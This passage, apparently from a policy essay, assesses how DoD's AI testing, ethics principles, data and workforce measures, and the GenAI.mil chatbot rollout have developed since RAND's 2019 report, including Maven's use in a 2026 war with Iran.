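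Commentators disagreed about the memorandum's direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treated the testing language as a departure from earlier guidance, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The deadlines lend some support to the second reading, because agencies had 120 days both to speed up their purchases of advanced models and to write the methods for testing them. New models could easily arrive before the methods were ready.

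The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observed that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". In the memorandum, issued six and a half years after RAND's report, the White House still had to order common test methods and a place to use them. The memorandum also does not adopt T-5. It makes research on reliable and controllable AI a priority but does not require a test budget for each project.

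### Project Maven in the war on Iran

By then DoD was already using AI in a major war. In 2019, RAND classed Project Maven as mission-support AI because it helped analysts in the United States search drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, does much more. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described the system on its website as a "tactical AI platform" that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time.

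The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked in parallel and prepared some targets in advance.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes the software, said there was no evidence that its product was at fault. DoD had not released its findings by November 26, so AI's role remains in dispute.

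Both accounts could be partly true. If Maven correctly displayed an old record that listed the school as a military site, the software worked as designed, but people still relied on it too much. A test of how well Maven detects objects would not have revealed that danger. Testers would have had to examine the age of the records, the warnings that users saw and the time they had to act on them, all at the pace of a real campaign.

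Whether this counts as operational AI at scale depends on how one classifies Maven. People still approve the strikes, as they would with a planning tool. But the pace was fast, the setting hostile and the consequences of error grave, which are the conditions RAND used to define operational AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system.

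On that view, DoD used operational AI on a large scale a little over six years after RAND forecast that most such uses would take more than ten. But RAND had allowed that individual systems might arrive early, and by "at scale" it meant use throughout DoD. Maven is evidence that AI is now central to choosing targets, but not that it is central to air defenses, ships or aircraft. Heavy use also doesn't prove that a system was adequately tested, since commanders can adopt one for its speed long before anyone has measured how often it is wrong.

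### Where responsible AI came from

The Minab strike also raises ethical questions. RAND's sponsor had told the team to leave ethics to the Defense Innovation Board, which approved its proposed principles on October 31, 2019, nearly seven weeks before RAND published. RAND advised DoD to follow principles like these when pursuing AI for combat and mission support. In February 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) announced that DoD had formally adopted the Board's principles.

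The principles are that DoD's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people exercise judgment and remain accountable, and "equitable" that DoD takes steps to minimize unintended bias. The other three overlap with RAND's advice on testing:

- Traceable: staff should understand the technology, and its methods and data sources should be open to audit. RAND's concern with checking training data points the same way.
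- Reliable: each system should have well-defined uses, and DoD should test its safety and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life. This fits RAND's points about retraining and about building tests in from the start.
- Governable: DoD should be able to detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. RAND's conditions for live monitoring expose a gap here, because a crew may have an off switch and be unable to afford to use it.

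In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum that reaffirmed the principles and set out work to implement them. She called for a testing framework that would include real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. RAND had been wary of monitoring as a substitute for testing, but Hicks largely met that objection by making it one part of a larger system. In June 2022 DoD issued an implementation pathway that assigned tasks to particular offices. The Department of the Air Force still lists the memorandum among its AI policy documents.

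The CDAO added a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023, a voluntary set of assessments and tools for project teams to use from design to retirement. It said it based the toolkit on earlier guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an engineering standard on ethics. It did not name RAND as a source. The memorandum and the pathway were written to carry out the Board's principles. Their drafters may have read RAND's report, but the overlap on testing is no evidence that they did, because the Board had already called for testing throughout a system's life.

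The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), gave the principles more force. It required realistic testing of autonomous weapons and required any AI in them to be consistent with the principles and the pathway. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive did not include specific protocols for testing AI.

Hegseth's 2026 strategy uses "responsible AI" in a different sense, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Department of War is to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Within 180 days, its contracts for AI services were to include standard language permitting "any lawful use". The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not mention the five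 principles.

It doesn't repeal them either. *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026) noted that the strategy left in place DoD's long-stated preference for "meaningful human control", but warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. (The directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser.) Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, which makes the future of the pathway and the toolkit uncertain. A legal standard cannot replace them, because a lawful use can still depend on software that nobody has shown to work.

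Trump's June memorandum restored some of the principles' substance without naming them. It makes commanders accountable for how their units use AI and requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It also gave Hegseth until early September 2026 to revise Directive 3000.09. The principles' force in weapons policy now depends largely on whether the revised directive keeps the clause that made them binding.

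## Data and people: the shortages RAND found and what was done

In 2019, a supply or personnel office that wanted to use AI was more likely to be held up by its own records, or by having nobody who knew how to build or buy the software, than by enemies fooling that software. Tarraf and colleagues treated data and talent as separate dimensions, but the two shortages were alike in that DoD didn't know what data or talent it already had.

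### Records that did not fit together

DoD had less data for training machine learning programs than its tens of thousands of software applications would suggest. Many of these applications dated from a time when DoD stored only what somebody needed right away, and they often kept a total or an average and discarded the details behind it. Limited bandwidth kept some sensor data from leaving the field, and some offices never digitized their records.

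Analysts also struggled to get access to existing data. Some owners feared a security breach, while others saw their data as a source of influence or wanted to avoid oversight. Several interviewees said that it often took most of a year to get the data needed to answer a question, and then as long as six months to understand them. An officer on a six-month loan to the JAIC could have left before receiving any data.

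RAND illustrated the problem of understanding data with a hypothetical Army database that gives the number of tanks at a facility. The database doesn't specify whether the number covers working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit, or every tank on the site. A clerk at the facility may know, but a program can't learn this from the database.

In an invented example, two bases each have 60 tanks, 40 of them working, and each uses 120 of a certain part every month. The first base records all 60 tanks, but the second records only the 40 that work. A program that forecasts demand for parts would calculate two per tank at the first base and three at the second, so the second base would appear to wear out its tanks 50 percent faster. A better algorithm wouldn't fix this, and neither would data from more bases that count tanks differently.

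Bad data held back even enterprise AI, which is used in offices rather than in combat and which RAND expected to reach wide use first. Enterprise software often has to combine records from several systems, and DoD had rarely designed its systems to work together. Leaders sometimes got different values for the same fact in two briefings, which made them less willing to trust any data. Data problems were a main barrier for both Project Maven and the JAIC's early work on predicting equipment maintenance.

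When a contractor processed DoD's data, it was often unclear who owned the result, and DoD could need that contractor to keep using its own information.

Companies had many of the same problems, and none of those RAND interviewed knew a quick way to get clean data. Some interviewees thought finance was doing somewhat better than other parts of DoD because Congress had insisted on auditable accounts. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that steady pressure for one specific result may improve data more than a general order to do so.

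### Counting AI workers

DoD had no AI occupation, military or civilian, so it couldn't count its AI workers. They held jobs as operations researchers, program analysts, scientists and engineers. One interviewee said the Army had fewer than 500 data scientists, and another said that less than 5 percent of Air Force personnel had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

Many interviewees talked about cyber staff instead, because DoD had spent five years reclassifying that workforce and at least had categories for it. Tarraf and colleagues disagreed with the interviewees who treated AI, software, cyber and data science as more or less interchangeable. Some companies were retraining software engineers to develop machine learning, but the team thought this would not make the engineers experts in it.

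The number of specialists DoD needed also depended on whether it planned to build AI or buy it. Some interviewees wanted the services to develop combat AI themselves. Others thought contractors were better placed to do so, and that DoD mainly needed people who understood both AI and purchasing, who were scarce.

Every industry interviewee found AI specialists hard to hire and keep, and said these specialists tended to change jobs every two to four years. DoD was used to much longer careers. It also paid less than industry and hired slowly, and some interviewees believed that officers who stayed in technical work had poorer chances of promotion.

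Personnel officials were less worried. They thought DoD already had enough flexibility in hiring and pay, and that the services only had to use it for AI. They cited the Cyber Excepted Service, which has its own hiring rules for civilians, and recent legal changes that made it easier to bring in civilian specialists as officers. They may have been right, but without a count of AI workers, neither they nor their critics could show whether the existing powers were bringing in enough people.

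### Outside firms and users

RAND found a similar pattern in innovation. Startups faced slow and costly contracting, and one interviewee said even "rapid" acquisition could take two years. Newer offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit showed early promise in reaching these firms, but companies working for DoD still found it hard to get DoD data. Inside the department, developers had little or no regular contact with the people who would use their products.

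### The recommendations and the problem of secrecy

Tarraf and colleagues made two strategic and two tactical recommendations on these subjects:

- S-3: DoD should treat data as a critical resource, keep improving how it collects and prepares them, and share them more widely while protecting them.
- S-4: DoD should embrace "permeability", the ease with which people move between military, civilian government, industry and academic jobs, along with an appropriate level of openness.
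- T-6: every DoD agency should create or strengthen links between AI researchers, developers and operators.
- T-7: DoD's chief data officer should make some data sets available to outside AI researchers.

Recommendation S-3 involved changing habits as much as technology. Danielle Tarraf, the lead author, said DoD would have to "fundamentally transform its culture into a data-enabled one", ExecutiveGov reported. For recommendation T-6, the team suggested that focus groups of finance or health-care staff work with developers of office AI. For other kinds of AI, each service could have an experimental unit to try new technology, starting when it was only a whiteboard sketch.

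Recommendation T-7, on releasing data, was the most delicate. The team wrote in the summary that the chief data officer "should" release data, but wrote in the recommendations chapter only that the officer "should consider" it. There are good reasons to hesitate. Releasing maintenance records might attract talented researchers, but an enemy might also use the records to work out how many aircraft are fit to fly. If DoD published the images it had used to train a system, an adversary could study them to find the system's weaknesses.

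The team noted that the data need not concern critical missions. Noncritical data are safer to release but may be less useful for solving DoD's own problems. Data unrelated to weapons can still be sensitive. One academic interviewee called DoD's long-term health records a gold mine, but letting researchers use them freely would risk patients' privacy.

S-4 has a similar difficulty. People in industry and universities told RAND that DoD could compete for talent by emphasizing its mission. Tarraf and colleagues replied that a mission is a weak attraction if employees can't talk about it. A specialist who spends three years on secret work may have little to show the next employer, which matters a lot in a field where people often change jobs. But frequent job changes also mean that more people leave with knowledge DoD wants to protect. RAND left the hardest part of S-4 to DoD, which had to work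 out how much openness was "appropriate" and who should decide.

### New policies and old gaps

DoD published a data strategy in October 2020. Its seven goals were to make data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. These goals correspond closely to the faults RAND found, but that is poor evidence of RAND's influence because DoD had set very similar goals in its Net-Centric Data Strategy of 2003. RAND found most of the same faults 16 years after that earlier strategy, which suggests that goals alone don't change much.

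Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks went further in May 2021, ordering DoD's offices to share data more widely and list it in a common catalog. She also made Advana the main data platform for senior leaders. Advana had grown out of the effort to audit DoD's finances, the area where RAND's interviewees had seen some progress.

DoD's education policy also had sources other than RAND's report. The JAIC issued an AI education strategy in September 2020 because Congress had ordered one in the 2020 NDAA, which the Senate passed on the day RAND published its report. In October 2019, DoD's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* had already ranked people and organization, ahead of technology, as the biggest challenges.

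Diana Gehlhaus, one of the RAND report's co-authors, went on to study AI talent at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *The DOD’s Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) argued that DoD already employed people with AI skills but identified and used them poorly. If so, DoD should find these specialists and give them suitable work before competing with technology companies for more.

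In December 2023, four years after RAND's report, the Government Accountability Office reported that DoD still had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. DoD had created codes for some AI jobs, but had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps or set a timeline for them. Because it had not fully identified this workforce, DoD could not prove that its existing hiring powers were sufficient.

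The Army took two steps in 2025 that resemble S-4, though neither can be traced to RAND. In June it commissioned four technology executives, with backgrounds at Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. The commissions are a literal case of permeability, but four senior advisers don't make up for a shortage of engineers. The commissions also create a risk of conflicts of interest, because Palantir and OpenAI both sell AI to DoD.

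In December 2025 the Army announced an AI specialty for officers, which it had been considering when RAND did its interviews six years earlier. The specialty should at least let the Army count some of its AI officers and give them a recognized career, though it does not cover civilians or the other services.

Meanwhile, DoD was losing technical staff. RAND had cited the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists, as an example of how DoD could attract top talent despite lower pay. In April 2025, Politico reported that nearly all of the team's staff were resigning under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. RAND had expected turnover among specialists, but its approach works only if DoD keeps recruiting new ones.

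### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 DoD launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. It is the department's largest test of enterprise AI so far. According to Joint Base San Antonio, some employees first wondered whether the invitation was a cybersecurity test. Posters around the Pentagon and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that it was real.

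Generative AI use in DoD grew quickly, according to figures that James Mazol, a senior research official, gave on September 22, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). Roughly 80,000 people in DoD had been using it when the second Trump administration took office, mostly on what Mazol called "homebrew" models. By September 2026, 1.7 million of DoD's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

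Other published figures differ from these. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the higher number in its title to a top DoD official. A service can't have more users in one week than it has ever had, so either the two officials counted different things or Mazol's total was out of date.

In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as "daily" users. This was probably a mistake. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the same total from Emil Michael, DoD's research chief, without calling it daily, and Mazol's count of near-daily users three months later was a third as large.

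A large share of the people with accounts must have used the service only occasionally. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts by May. That averages about 44 each over five and a half months, or roughly two a week, though the typical rate was probably higher because many people had joined late. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that staff had also built 100,000 "agents", programs that carry out tasks for them, but that total doesn't show how many are still used.

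There is much less evidence that the service improves DoD's work. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Glassman, a DoD science official, had asked a short-staffed team to write a report for Congress with GenAI.mil. The team came back about a week later and told him it was their best report in five years. Glassman didn't name the report, so nobody outside DoD could compare it with the earlier ones. Companies that RAND interviewed mostly judged their AI by money saved or earned, and DoD has published no comparable figures for GenAI.mil.

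GenAI.mil reached this size without DoD first fixing its data. Its suppliers trained the models, and users can upload documents, so it is useful for drafting, summarizing and looking things up. But it can't recover information that DoD never recorded. If a user uploads the ambiguous tank database and asks how many tanks are ready to move, the answer may be fluent but wrong. Predicting maintenance across a whole fleet still depends on the slower work that S-3 called for.

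Buying models from companies also meant DoD didn't have to hire people who could build them, but it made DoD dependent on its suppliers. GenAI.mil at first offered only Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the addition of ChatGPT on February 9, but users didn't get it until August 31, when DoD also added Grok. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that both are approved for sensitive but unclassified information.

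DoD had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while DoD insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. DoD then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that these actions were "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported. Some of RAND's interviewees had worried in 2019 that public unease about military AI would discourage companies from working with DoD, whereas Anthropic was willing to supply DoD but did not accept its terms.

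The growth of AI use has created a new shortage of computing power. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". Stanley wanted DoD to choose models of the right size for each job, to reduce the cost of running them. To do that, DoD would need people in ordinary offices who can tell when a small model is good enough, and it has only begun to count the staff who might have that skill.
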